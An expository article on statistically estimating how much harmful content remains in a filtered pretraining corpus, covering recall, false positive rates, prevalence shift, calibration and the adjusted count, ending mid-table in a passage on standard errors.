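# Estimating How Much Harmful Content Remains in a Filtered Training Corpus

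## What a filter removes and what it leaves

Large language models learn from pretraining corpora, which are collections of hundreds of millions or billions of documents, mostly web pages. Some of that text is toxic, some could help a reader build a weapon, and attackers may have planted some of it. Pretraining data filtering means removing such documents before training starts. Nobody can read a whole corpus, so developers use automatic classifiers, which flag some harmless pages and miss some harmful ones.

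The amount of harmful content left after filtering therefore has to be estimated. Machine-learning researchers call this kind of task quantification, which means estimating how common a class of items is in a collection rather than labelling each item correctly. When the class is rare, a classifier can label nearly every document correctly and still give a badly wrong total for that class.

A document counts as harmful here if it meets the filter's written definition, which can be narrower than the ordinary meaning of the word. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) used medical text as a safe stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Its definition includes symptoms, diagnoses and virology but excludes psychiatry, public health and healthcare policy, so an article on vaccination policy left in the corpus does not count as harmful content the filter missed.

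### The pipeline

A classifier gives every document a score that rises with apparent harmfulness, and the developer picks a threshold. The developer removes documents that score at or above the threshold and trains the model on the rest, called the retained corpus. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) describe using this basic method at the AI company Anthropic to filter text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Their classifier was a small fine-tuned language model, and the run they highlight used a threshold of 0.939.

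Some pipelines run a fast test before the classifier. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built a blocklist of 6,178 technical terms related to biological threats. Documents with fewer than two of the terms pass without further checks. The others can go on to a classifier, which scores a long document in chunks and flags the whole document if any chunk scores above 0.0105. For their main pretraining corpus of 409,935,485 documents, they used only the blocklist and removed every document with two or more of the terms. These made up 8.42% of the documents, or about 34.5 million.

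The thresholds 0.939 and 0.0105 belong to different classifiers with different scales, and neither by itself indicates how strict the filter was. To judge strictness, we need to know how many harmful and harmless documents score above and below each threshold.

### Counting the four kinds of document

Every document is either harmful or harmless, and the filter either flags it or does not. That gives four counts:

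| | Flagged (removed pile) | Not flagged (retained corpus) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | a | b | a + b |
| Harmless | c | d | c + d |
| Total | a + c | b + d | N |

The standard measures are ratios of these counts:

- Prevalence is the share of all documents that are harmful, (a + b)/N.
- Recall is the share of harmful documents that the filter flags, a/(a + b).
- The false positive rate is the share of harmless documents that the filter flags, c/(c + d).
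- Precision is the share of flagged documents that are harmful, a/(a + c).
- Residual prevalence is the share of the retained corpus that is harmful, b/(b + d).

Residual prevalence follows from the first three. Write π for prevalence, R for recall and F for the false positive rate. The corpus holds Nπ harmful documents, and the filter misses a share 1 − R of them, so b = Nπ(1 − R). It also holds N(1 − π) harmless documents, of which a share 1 − F stay, so d = N(1 − π)(1 − F). Dividing b by b + d cancels N:

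$$\text{residual prevalence} = \frac{\pi(1-R)}{\pi(1-R) + (1-\pi)(1-F)}$$

When harmful documents are rare and the filter flags few harmless ones, the denominator is close to 1, so residual prevalence is roughly π(1 − R), the original prevalence times the miss rate.

The table shows what a filter with a 1% false positive rate would remove and leave in a hypothetical corpus of one billion documents, 0.1% of which are harmful. It gives results for recalls of 95% and 70%.

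| | Recall 95% | Recall 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful documents removed | 950,000 | 700,000 |
| Harmless documents removed | 9,990,000 | 9,990,000 |
| Size of the removed pile | 10,940,000 | 10,690,000 |
| Precision | 8.7% | 6.5% |
| Harmful documents retained | 50,000 | 300,000 |
| Residual prevalence | about 1 in 20,000 | about 1 in 3,300 |

The weaker filter leaves six times as many harmful documents as the stronger one, but it removes only about 2% fewer documents overall. More than 90% of the documents each filter removes are harmless, so the number removed is almost useless for estimating recall. It is also a poor estimate of prevalence, because each filter flags about 1.1% of the corpus, more than ten times the true share of harmful documents.

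The false positive rate barely affects the residual. Increasing it from 1% to 5% at 95% recall would remove another 40 million harmless documents, including useful text, but would raise residual prevalence only from about 1 in 19,800 to about 1 in 19,000. The amount of harmful content left depends on its original prevalence and on recall, neither of which the developer observes directly.

Recall depends on the threshold. Glarou and Jaggi report results at three thresholds for one classifier on FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of educational web pages. The threshold with the best F1 score (a single figure that balances precision against recall) would have left 15% of medical documents in the corpus. For the filter itself, they removed the highest-scoring documents until a fifth of the corpus's text was gone. This removed 99% of medical documents at a precision of 0.45, so more than half of the removed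 documents were not medical. Selecting only the highest-scoring 5% of the text gave a precision of 0.94 but a recall of 0.51. Its high precision made this selection well suited to picking clear examples of medical text, which is how they used it.

If we treat shares of text as shares of documents, which is only approximately right, the figures for both the shallow and the deep cut imply that about 9% of the corpus is medical. The residual prevalence would then be about 5% after the shallow cut and about 0.1% after the deep cut. The second estimate is fragile because, when recall is nearly complete, a half-point error in recall can change the estimated residual by half or more. A recall reported as 99% could be anything from 98.5% to 99.5% before rounding, which puts the residual between about 0.17% and 0.06%.

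A low residual does not imply a good filter, either. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, study the same two-by-two table for searches in which the flagged items are the ones people want to keep, such as documents relevant to a lawsuit. In their example, 1% of items are relevant, and an audit shows that the relevant items the search missed make up at most 0.5% of the collection. The search could still have missed half of the relevant items. In the billion-document example, 99.9% of the corpus is harmless before any filtering.

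### Why the filter cannot count its own misses

An obvious check is to run the classifier again on the retained corpus and count what it flags. At the same threshold the answer is zero. The retained corpus is by construction the set of documents that scored below the threshold, and the same classifier gives the same documents the same scores. The count is zero when 50,000 harmful documents remain and zero when 300,000 do. It would also be zero if the classifier had assigned its scores at random, provided that it kept them. (A few documents may cross the line if someone changes how the text is split or cleaned between the two runs, but this reflects the processing and has nothing to do with harm.)

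Chen and colleagues are careful to describe their filtered dataset as containing only harmless content "(as determined by the classifier)". Without that qualifier, the description would be a claim about b, the harmful documents that got through.

Estimates of how much harmful content remains after filtering can depend heavily on the detector. C4 is a web corpus that was filtered by matching against a list of offensive words. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) measured toxic language in it in two ways. Matching against another word list marked 0.01% of documents as toxic, while a classifier trained on examples from Wikipedia and Twitter marked 5.75%, more than 500 times as many. The first figure is low largely because the detection method resembles the filter. The second is not a reliable measure of the true rate either, because the classifier also has false positives and a document counted as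 toxic if any single sentence triggered it. The comparison therefore doesn't establish how much toxic language actually remains in C4.

Relabelling the removed documents, even by hand, gives estimates of a and c, but estimating b requires labels from the retained corpus. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) scored a web-scale corpus with a classifier that sorts documents into six levels of severity, and treated levels 3 to 5 as harmful. They then had a stronger language model relabel samples of the flagged documents. Of 975 documents at the top level, the stronger model confirmed 2.7% as severe and judged 61% benign. Typical false alarms were domain registration records, safety data sheets and source code. These results help measure the classifier's precision, but Minder and colleagues point out that samples drawn only from flagged documents cannot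 measure what it missed.

### What "how much" can mean

The 50,000 documents in the example are an absolute count, and 1 in 20,000 is a share of documents. Developers also report shares of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. The share of documents can differ widely from the share of tokens, because documents vary in length and training uses some more often than others.

Document length alone can make a harmful share measured in tokens very different from one measured in documents. In *Raising Bars, Not Parameters*, Fatimah, Corrêa and colleagues (2026) built a Hindi corpus in which a toxicity filter set aside 498,892 of 83,580,399 documents. The flagged documents were nearly three times as long as the average, so they made up 0.6% of the documents but 1.7% of the tokens (1.55 billion of 92.25 billion). If the missed documents in the billion-document example were also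 nearly three times as long as the average, they would make up 1 in 20,000 documents but about 1 in 7,000 tokens.

Even the token share depends on which tokens one counts. A long, mostly harmless document may contain one harmful paragraph. Counting every token in that document overstates the amount of harmful text, while judging the document by its main subject may leave the paragraph out of the count. Rathi and Radford (2026) argue in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that models can learn a capability from short passages within documents, and that a filter working on whole documents has to discard a lot of harmless text to catch them.

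The number of harmful documents left after filtering grows with the corpus, even if their share stays constant. Ten billion documents filtered to the same residual prevalence would contain about 500,000 harmful ones. Replacing the documents a filter removes also raises the number. Chen and colleagues drew their filtered dataset from a larger initial pool so that it would have as many examples as the unfiltered one. If a filter removes a fifth of the documents, restoring the original size this way requires 25% more raw text, so the filter also misses 25% more harmful documents.

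Repetition also affects how much harmful text a model trains on. The corpus that Minder and colleagues used contains documents repeated 2 to 7 times. Their classifier put 4.7% of distinct documents at level 3 or above, but those documents supplied 5.5% of the training tokens. Both figures include the classifier's false alarms. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, explains that unequal repetition arises because the developers rank web pages by quality within each topic and repeat the better ones more often. In one example, they drop the bottom 40% of pages and include the top 5% seven times.

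The model's total exposure to harmful text is then the sum, over the harmful documents that remain, of how many times training uses each one. Suppose that 20,000 of the 50,000 missed documents are junk pages in the discarded 40%, that 2,500 are in the top 5% and are used seven times each, and that the rest are used once. The total is 45,000 uses. If the missed documents are instead mostly well-written technical articles, with 10,000 in the top 5% and none in the discarded 40%, the total is 110,000, even though the filter missed the same number of documents. The second case seems more worrying for dangerous scientific knowledge, because the clear technical writing that teaches it best may also rank highly for quality.

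Whichever unit a developer chooses, the calculation needs a recall and a false positive rate, which normally come from a labelled test set. Prevalence shift is a difference between two collections in the share of documents that are harmful, when the kinds of harmful documents and the kinds of harmless documents stay the same, in the same proportions. It arises here because test sets need plenty of harmful examples, while such documents are usually far rarer in a web corpus and rarer still in the retained corpus. In the test set that O'Brien and colleagues used for their filters, about 36% of the examples are harmful.

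## Why benchmark scores misstate prevalence on the web

The simplest way to estimate how much of a corpus is harmful is to run a classifier over it and report the share of documents it flags, a method quantification researchers call "classify and count". The estimate can be close on the labelled benchmark used to test the classifier and still be wrong by a factor of ten on the web. Part of the error comes solely from how rare harmful documents are on the web, and the rest comes from web documents looking different from benchmark documents.

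### Counting flags when harmful documents are rare

The flagged documents are the harmful ones that the classifier catches plus the harmless ones that it flags by mistake. With π for prevalence, R for recall and F for the false positive rate, as before:

$$\text{flagged share} = R\pi + F(1-\pi)$$

This equals the true prevalence only when the false positives exactly make up for the misses, that is, when F(1 − π) = π(1 − R). Solving for π gives the break-even prevalence:

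$$\pi^* = \frac{F}{F + (1-R)}$$

Below π*, false positives outnumber misses and counting flags overstates prevalence. Above it, counting flags understates prevalence.

For a filter with 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate, the break-even point, where the share of documents flagged equals the share that are harmful, is about 17%. On a benchmark where half the documents are harmful, this filter flags 48%, slightly less than the true share. In the billion-document example, where 0.1% of documents are harmful, a developer who counted the filter's flags would report 1.1%, eleven times the true figure.

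The count also changes little when the amount of harmful content changes. If harmful documents became half as common, the flagged share would fall only from 1.094% to 1.047%, and if they disappeared, it would still be 1%.

González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023), in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, measured the error of classify and count in estimating the share of favourable Amazon product reviews. They trained classifiers on sets of 5,000 reviews and tested them on samples of 500, varying the share of favourable reviews in both. The average error was 3.5 percentage points when the shares matched, about 17 when they differed by 50 points, and 48 when they differed by 90. An error of 3.5 points may be tolerable for product reviews, but it is 35 times a prevalence of 0.1%.

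A filter can score well on a benchmark and still give a wrong count of unsafe sites on the web. *InSTA* (2025), a project that trains AI agents on websites, tested three language models as filters for unsuitable sites, using 50 safe and 50 unsafe domains. The published accuracy, precision and recall imply that the weakest model, Llama 3.1 70B, flagged all 50 unsafe domains and 15 of the safe ones. The table applies each model's rates to a collection in which 0.1% of sites are unsafe.

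| | Recall | Precision on the benchmark | Implied false positive rate | Flagged share at 0.1% prevalence | Precision at 0.1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 100% | 77% | 30% | 30.1% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 91% | 10% | 10.1% | 1.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 98% | 96% | 4% | 4.1% | 2.4% |

*InSTA* concludes that Llama 3.1 70B is good enough to detect most harmful sites, since recall matters most for a safety filter. That is reasonable for keeping agents away from harmful sites, but the same filter would be useless for counting them. The benchmark is also too small to measure the false positive rate needed for a count. It has 50 safe domains, so the smallest nonzero rate it can measure is 2%, twenty times the prevalence in this example.

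Some common summary measures don't show how precision falls as harmful content becomes rarer. ROC AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random harmful item above a random harmless one, doesn't depend on prevalence. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) describes a hypothetical defence that screens 100,000 interactions and stops 90% of attacks. As attacks become rarer, its precision falls more than tenfold while its ROC AUC stays the same. When attacks make up 0.1% of interactions, even a defence that wrongly intervenes in only 0.1% of benign ones has a precision of 47.4%, so more than half of its interventions are mistakes. The paper recommends reporting precision over a range of plausible base rates, because developers rarely know the true rate precisely.

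### What a score of 0.9 means on the web

Averaging the classifier's scores instead of counting flagged documents would avoid having to choose a threshold. If the classifier is calibrated on a collection, meaning that, for example, 80% of the documents it scores at 0.8 are harmful, then the average score equals the prevalence. But as González and colleagues point out, a classifier generally cannot be calibrated for two collections that differ in prevalence.

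A classifier calibrated on a benchmark can overstate the chance that a web document is harmful, because harmful documents are rarer on the web. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless documents, and a classifier gives ten of them a score of 0.9. If the classifier is calibrated on the benchmark, nine of those ten are harmful and one is harmless, so 0.9% of harmful documents and 0.1% of harmless documents get this score. Suppose also that a million web documents include 1,000 harmful and 999,000 harmless ones. At the same rates, nine harmful and 999 harmless documents score 0.9. The chance that one of these documents is harmful is 9 in 1,008, or about 0.9%, compared with 90% on the benchmark.

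The general rule is easiest to write in odds, which are the probability of an event divided by the probability that it does not happen. A probability of 0.9 is odds of 9. If each class keeps its make-up, Bayes' rule gives

$$\text{odds on the web} = \text{odds on the benchmark} \times \frac{\pi_{\text{web}}/(1-\pi_{\text{web}})}{\pi_{\text{bench}}/(1-\pi_{\text{bench}})}$$

For a benchmark in which half the examples are harmful, the denominator is 1. At a web prevalence of 0.1%, the numerator is 1/999, so the correction turns odds of 9 into odds of 9/999, which is the same 0.9% probability. The next table gives other scores.

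| Score, calibrated on a half-harmful benchmark | Chance of harm at 1% prevalence | Chance of harm at 0.1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 8.3% | 0.9% |
| 0.99 | 50% | 9% |
| 0.999 | 91% | 50% |

A benchmark with a smaller share of harmful examples needs a smaller correction. If a classifier's scores are calibrated on a test set that is 36% harmful, like the one O'Brien and colleagues used, a score of 0.9 would correspond to about a 1.6% probability of harm on the web at 0.1% prevalence.

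Averaging uncorrected scores can be even worse than counting flags. Suppose harmful documents score 0.95 on average and harmless ones 0.05. On the benchmark, where half the documents are harmful, the overall average is 50%, which is correct. On the web, where 0.1% are harmful, it would be about 5.1%, or fifty times the true prevalence, because almost all the documents are harmless and they add an average of 0.05 each.

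The odds correction needs the web prevalence as an input, so it cannot estimate that prevalence by itself. It also assumes that the scores were calibrated on the benchmark, and they often aren't. Wu and Resnick (2024), in *Calibrate-Extrapolate*, warn that a score between 0 and 1 may never have been meant as a probability, and that deep neural networks tend to be overconfident. *Safety-Flag* (2026) measured the calibration of recent content moderators on benchmarks. For models built for moderation, stated confidence and actual frequency differed by an average of 13 percentage points on benchmarks with no documented overlap with their training data. For general-purpose language models, the average gap was 20.5 points. These averages describe benchmark items, and the gap could be much smaller among the very low scores that most web pages receive. But if the prevalence is 0.1%, an average gap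 of even one point on harmless pages would be ten times the prevalence being estimated.

### Which measurements carry over

The odds correction rests on the assumption that each class keeps its make-up. To see when that holds, write X for the text of a document and Y for its label, harmful or harmless. The joint distribution of texts and labels splits in two ways:

$$P(X,Y) = P(X\mid Y)\,P(Y) = P(Y\mid X)\,P(X)$$

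P(Y) is the prevalence of harmful documents, and P(X) is the distribution of document texts. P(X | Y) is the distribution of texts within each class, harmful or harmless. P(Y | X) is the probability that a document with a given text is harmful. The standard kinds of shift between a benchmark and a corpus differ in which of these stays fixed.

| | What changes | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence shift | The share of documents that are harmful | The make-up of each class |
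| Covariate shift | The mix of documents | The chance that a given document is harmful |
| Concept shift | Which documents count as harmful | Possibly the mix of documents, but not the link between text and label |

Under prevalence shift, recall and the false positive rate are the same on the web as on the benchmark. Recall cannot change if harmful documents look the same and the classifier and threshold are the same. The classifier's scores are no longer calibrated, but the odds correction fixes this. The adjusted count, which corrects the flagged share for known error rates, relies on recall and the false positive rate staying the same.

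Under covariate shift, a classifier's recall can change even though no document's label has changed. Suppose a classifier catches 95% of harmful posts that contain slurs and 40% of those that do not. If 90% of the harmful posts in a benchmark contain slurs, its recall there is 89.5%. On a web corpus where only half of the harmful posts contain slurs, its recall is 67.5%. In *Safety-Flag*, for example, a model with few false alarms missed a statement, containing no slur or profanity, that disabled children should be kept out of public schools.

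Wu and Resnick show that covariate shift can break a classifier's calibration even though each document's chance of being harmful stays the same, because different kinds of document can receive the same score. Suppose that insulting forum posts and news reports quoting insults both score 0.8, and that 95% of the posts but only 5% of the reports are harmful. If the benchmark has five such posts for every report, 80% of the documents scored 0.8 are harmful, and the classifier looks perfectly calibrated. If the corpus has five reports for every post, only 20% of the documents with that score are harmful.

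Under concept shift, no measurement made on the old labels is safe to reuse. González and colleagues know of no quantification method designed to counter concept shift, and argue that any such method would have to learn from new labelled examples. None of the methods they tested was robust to every kind of shift they simulated.

Wu and Resnick suggest that a developer decide which kind of shift to expect by asking whether the label produces the text or the text produces the label. A shopper decides whether to recommend a product and then writes a review, which makes a stable class make-up plausible. Other readers judge from the text whether the review is helpful, which makes covariate shift the more natural model. Harmful content in a web corpus mostly resembles the second case, because a document is harmful if its text meets a written definition. Poisoned pages planted by an attacker are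 closer to the first. For ordinary web text, a developer needs evidence before assuming that the harmful class has the same make-up on the web as in a benchmark.

### Comments and web pages

Many toxicity classifiers were trained on short comments. Perspective API, a widely used toxicity scorer from Google's Jigsaw unit, was trained on comments from sites such as Wikipedia and the New York Times. A web page can be hundreds of times longer than a comment. One common solution, which O'Brien and colleagues used, is to score the page in chunks and use the highest score. Scoring more chunks makes the classifier more likely to catch a harmful passage, but also more likely to flag a harmless page by mistake. If it wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless chunks, and its errors on different chunks are independent, it will wrongly flag almost 10% of harmless pages that are 20 chunks long.

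Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, applied Perspective API to two training corpora, C4 and the Pile. Documents with high toxicity scores were 2.5 times as long as the average in C4 and 3.5 times as long in the Pile. The researchers suggest that books may explain this, since they are long and contain strong language and erotic subjects. Errors that accumulate with length could contribute too, but the study had no human labels to tell the two explanations apart. The count also depends heavily on the threshold. In a version of C4 without its usual word-list filter, filtering at a threshold of 0.9 removed 5% of the data, compared with 24% at 0.5 and 39% at 0.3. All three thresholds are within the range that the API's documentation recommends.

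*Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025) tests classifiers on labelled web pages. Two experts at Microsoft labelled 491 pages under a definition that covers hate and violence, ideological harm, sexual content, illegal activity and self-harm. On these pages, Perspective API had a precision of 0.80 and a recall of only 0.51, even with the text cut into 500-character chunks and a threshold tuned for the task. HateBERT, a model trained on hate speech, had a recall of 0.29 on a larger set of pages labelled by a prompted language model. Fine-tuning HateBERT on web pages raised its recall to 0.78, but this improvement partly measures agreement with the model that labelled the pages.

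Much of Perspective API's loss of recall on web pages seems to come from a mismatch in definitions rather than from the length of the pages. Perspective API mainly learned to recognise hate, sexual content and bias, while the web-page definition includes such things as health misinformation and guides to fraud. In the same study, Mendu and colleagues also ran it on 1,680 short texts that OpenAI had released for testing moderation tools, and its recall was 0.55, hardly better than on web pages. The two test sets differ in other ways, so the comparison isn't clean.

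The classifier that Minder and colleagues audited comes from *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025). It was trained on 30,000 web documents, mostly safe, and 9,000 toxic examples from the forum 4chan, the ToxiGen dataset and a collection of toxic comments. For larger versions of the classifier, errors on unsafe examples also had 100 times the weight of errors on safe ones. This weighting suits a filter meant to miss as little as possible, but it has the opposite effect to the odds correction. In effect, the classifier learns from a collection in which the odds that a document is unsafe are 100 times higher, so it will tend to give a page with a 1% chance of being unsafe a probability of about 50%.

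In the corpus of Minder and colleagues, the classifier put 1.0% of distinct documents at its top level, but the stronger model confirmed only 2.7% of a sample of these as severe. The stronger model also moved 0.3% of a sample from the next two levels up to the top one. These results imply that severe documents among those flagged make up about 0.04% of the corpus, while the classifier's count is about 25 times as high. The true overstatement may be smaller, since the audit covered only flagged documents and would have missed any severe ones the classifier did not flag.

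### New crawls, other languages and other definitions

Web corpora come from crawls, which are snapshots of the web made at different times. A developer may test a filter on one crawl and use it on a later one. Longpre and colleagues built versions of C4 from crawls ending in 2013, 2016, 2019 and 2022, and found that toxicity scores fell slightly in later versions. The web may have become less toxic, or the classifier may have missed new toxic expressions. Wu and Resnick mention new terms as a source of error even when a classifier was trained on similar text.

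Our estimate of how much prevalence has changed can depend on which properties of the filter we assume stayed constant. Suppose the flagged share falls from 1.094% to 1.047% between two crawls. If recall and the false positive rate have stayed at 95% and 1%, the prevalence of harmful documents has halved. If instead the chance that a flagged document is harmful has stayed at 8.7%, and the harmful share of unflagged documents has not changed, prevalence has fallen by only about 4%. We cannot tell from the flagged shares alone which assumption is right.

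A new language is a harder case. The chance that a given text is harmful may well be the same as before, which would make this covariate shift, but the classifier may not have been trained on any text like it. González and colleagues explain that even a method well suited to covariate shift needs training data that covers the kinds of document in the new collection. A multilingual classifier may not solve this problem. *Common Corpus* (2025), a training corpus built largely from openly licensed and public-domain text, used a toxicity classifier called Celadon that covers nine languages. Celadon's developers trained it on 600,000 samples of historical text, many with scanning errors, and warn that it may not work on web text without adaptation.

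What counts as harmful can also differ between cultures. Mendu and colleagues, who worked only with English pages, give the example of a page encouraging head massages, which could offend people in cultures where the head is sacred. If the filter's definition of harm follows local norms, this is concept shift, and a developer would need new labels from people who know those norms.

Concept shift can occur even when the documents stay the same. Minder and colleagues counted levels 3 to 5 as harmful, which gave a harmful share of 4.7% of distinct documents. Counting everything above level 0 would have given 22.6%. Mendu and colleagues separate toxic pages from "topical" ones, such as news reports on violence or medical advice about self-harm. Using a language model, they labeled 3.9% of FineWeb, a large web corpus, as toxic and 10.6% as topical. Counting both classes as harmful could therefore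 make the estimate almost four times as high.

A benchmark's labels can follow a different definition of harmful content from the developer's. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which presents a moderation model, reviewed 1,420 of the model's apparent failures on an English benchmark. It judged that 77% of the apparent misses were benign content that the benchmark had mislabelled, such as obvious hyperbole and paraphrasing exercises. Only 3% of the apparent false alarms were labelling errors. If a classifier has a measured recall of 90%, 77% of its misses are not really harmful, and the labels of the items it caught are all right, its recall becomes 97.5%. However, the developers were judging their own product, and other reviewers might side with the benchmark more often.

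### Hard negatives

Benchmark designers often include hard negatives, harmless examples chosen because they resemble harmful ones. A biology textbook page is a hard negative for a filter for biological weapons content. Hard negatives are useful for training and comparing classifiers, but they change the make-up of the harmless class and therefore the false positive rate.

Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 20% of hard negatives and 0.1% of other harmless documents. If hard negatives make up half of the harmless documents in a benchmark, the false positive rate on the benchmark is about 10%. If they make up 1% of the harmless documents on the web, the rate there is about 0.3%, so the benchmark overstates it by a factor of more than thirty. A benchmark with no hard negatives would understate it, giving 0.1%, about a third of the web rate.

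We can check this against real data from Mendu and colleagues. To find pages worth labelling, they used a deliberately broad prompt to select about 50,000 candidates from a million random web pages, then drew most of their 491 test pages from those candidates. About a third of the test pages are toxic, assuming few are counted in more than one category. Their final labelling prompt, run on GPT-4o, had a precision of 0.87 and a recall of 0.79 on the test pages, which implies a false positive rate of roughly 6%.

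They then applied the same prompt to a million pages from C4 and it marked 2.1% as toxic. The flagged share is a weighted average of recall and the false positive rate, so it must lie between them. The false positive rate on C4 must therefore be at most 2.1%, which is no more than about a third of the rate on the test set. The test set's rate is probably higher because many of its harmless pages are borderline. Mendu and colleagues found that most of their smaller classifier's false positives were pages that report hateful or violent incidents without endorsing them.

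We cannot determine the real prevalence in C4 from this bound, because almost all of the flagged pages are toxic if the false positive rate there is close to zero, but almost none need be if it is close to 2%.

Ordinary pages can also cause errors that a benchmark of hard negatives would miss. When Maini and colleagues tried small language models as safety scorers, one model scored a page of kindergarten Christmas worksheets 3 out of 5, citing illegal activity. A benchmark designer looking for difficult cases would probably not include that page, but the web has a great many pages like it.

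One remedy is to label the kinds of document within each class and measure error rates for each kind separately. González and colleagues study shifts in which a hidden subclass becomes more common, and note that these reduce to prevalence shift once the subclasses are visible. But the developer then has to know which subclasses matter and estimate how common each is.

### Synthetic documents and a reversed ranking

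When real examples are hard to find, developers sometimes have a language model write the test documents. Both the harmful and the harmless documents can then differ from those on the web. Harmful web content might be a forum thread, a scanned manual or one paragraph in a long technical report, and harmless content includes everything else. Model-written documents tend to share a style, length and format, and they usually stay on their assigned subject.

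The Anthropic study by Chen and colleagues tested filters first on synthetic documents and then on real training data. The researchers had no labelled documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so they used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to generate examples. For harmless examples, the model answered chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, a broad academic exam for language models. For harmful ones, a version of the model without the usual refusals answered questions from WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge.

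Chen and colleagues compared several methods on this set by F1 score. The best, at 0.96, was a prompted classifier in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet checked each document against a written set of rules. A much smaller model, fine-tuned on labelled examples, scored 0.94. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was too expensive to run on the entire corpus, so they used the fine-tuned classifier for that, either alone or together with another method.

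Even if synthetic and real documents were alike, these F1 scores would be a poor guide to performance on the web. Suppose half the test set was harmful. A classifier with no false positives and a recall of 92.3% has an F1 of 0.96, and so does one with perfect recall and a false positive rate of 8.3%. In a corpus where 0.1% of documents are harmful, the first would flag 0.09% of documents and the second 8.4%. We therefore cannot tell from a lead of 0.02 in F1 which of two classifiers would do better on such a corpus.

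When Chen and colleagues filtered real pretraining data, the ranking reversed, and the fine-tuned classifier alone worked better than a two-step filter that combined it with the prompted classifier. Models trained on the two-step filter's output even did slightly better on questions about such weapons than models trained on unfiltered data. The researchers suggest that real documents may differ in distribution from the synthetic ones. They also suggest that harm may be too nuanced to specify in a prompt, whereas fine-tuning lets a model learn the boundary from examples.

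Both explanations are plausible, and there are others. Claude 3.5 Sonnet both wrote the test documents and judged them in the prompted classifier, which may have made the test easier for it than for the fine-tuned model. The two-step filter is also an imperfect test of the prompted classifier. If the second step reviewed only documents the first had flagged, it could remove false alarms but not recover harmful documents the first step had missed. At the same first-step threshold, the filter's recall therefore could not exceed the first step's.

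The reversal shows that a ranking on synthetic documents can fail to predict which filter works better on real ones, but it doesn't show which error rate changed. Chen and colleagues read samples of the flagged documents and found that the samples matched the content they wanted to remove, which is evidence of good precision. They report no similar check of the documents the filter let through, so the study gives no estimate of either filter's recall on real pretraining data.

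## Correcting a count with known error rates

A developer who knows a classifier's recall and false positive rate can work backwards from the share of documents it flags to the share that are harmful. Write q for the flagged share. Rearranging the earlier formula for it puts the prevalence in a single term:

$$q = R\pi + F(1-\pi) = F + (R-F)\pi$$

If nothing in the corpus is harmful, the classifier still flags a share F. Each percentage point of harmful documents then raises the flagged share by R − F points. Subtracting F and dividing by R − F therefore recovers the prevalence:

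$$\hat{\pi} = \frac{q-F}{R-F}$$

This estimate is called the adjusted count. In the billion-document example, the filter flags 1.094% of documents with a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 1%. The adjusted count is 0.094% divided by 0.94, or 0.1%, which is the true prevalence.

Rogan and Gladen published the formula for medical tests in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), after showing that the frequency of positive tests is a bad estimate of how common a disease is. Epidemiologists write the same formula using sensitivity (recall) and specificity (1 − F). Forman derived it again for machine learning in *Counting Positives Accurately Despite Inaccurate Classification* (2005), for uses such as counting news articles about terrorism each month.

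Forman tested the method on 21 text classification tasks. When 20% of the test documents were positive, the adjusted count converged on 20% as the number of positive training examples grew, while the raw count stayed wrong regardless of the amount of training data. With only 10 positive training examples, the adjusted count was too low, and adding negative examples made the underestimate worse. Developers of filters for rare kinds of harm may well have similarly few positive examples.

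The formula gives no estimate when R equals F. The classifier then flags the same share of any collection, so its count carries no information about prevalence.

### When the error rates carry over

The adjusted count is reliable only if the classifier has the same recall and false positive rate on the corpus as on the test set. This holds if the two collections differ only by prevalence shift. González and colleagues cite a proof that, in that case, the error of the adjusted count approaches zero as the sample grows. They add that an unchanged make-up within each class is difficult to achieve or verify in practice.

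Each rate is measured within one class, so the test set can contain any proportion of harmful documents. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025), a study of language models that grade other models' outputs, checked this by varying the share of positives in the labelled set while keeping the test set at 51% positive. The average bias of the adjusted count was below 0.7 percentage points. A rival method that calibrated the grader's scores gave estimates 14 points too low when 30% of the labelled set was positive, and 14 points too high when 70% was. The experiment changed only the class balance, so it confirms that the formula works when prevalence shifts, but it does not show that real collections differ only in prevalence.

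Error rates can vary widely between collections. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a language model to check whether recommended items existed in a catalogue. The model's error rate was 2.3% on the film dataset MovieLens, 7.5% on Yelp and 21.8% on Amazon.

A developer who has measured error rates separately for each kind of document can correct each kind's count with its own rates, then add up the results. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues recommend this approach for medical studies in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*.

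### How uncertain the estimate is

Suppose the classifier scores n documents from the corpus, and that its error rates come from m labelled harmful documents and r labelled harmless ones. Edwards and colleagues give Rogan and Gladen's formula for the variance, which in the notation used here is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{\pi}) \approx \frac{1}{(R-F)^2}\left[\frac{q(1-q)}{n} + \frac{R(1-R)\,\hat{\pi}^2}{m} + \frac{F(1-F)(1-\hat{\pi})^2}{r}\right]$$

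The three terms reflect uncertainty in the flagged share, the recall R and the false positive rate F. With millions of scored documents, the first term is close to zero. When harmful documents are rare, the second is also tiny because it contains the square of the prevalence. That leaves the uncertainty in F, which a small gap between R and F magnifies.

The table gives the standard error (the square root of the variance) for three hypothetical classifiers, assuming 1,000 labelled documents of each class and a very large corpus.

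| Recall | False positive rate | Standard error at 10% prevalence | At 1% prevalence | At 0.1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1% | 0.31 points | 0.33 points | 0.33 points |
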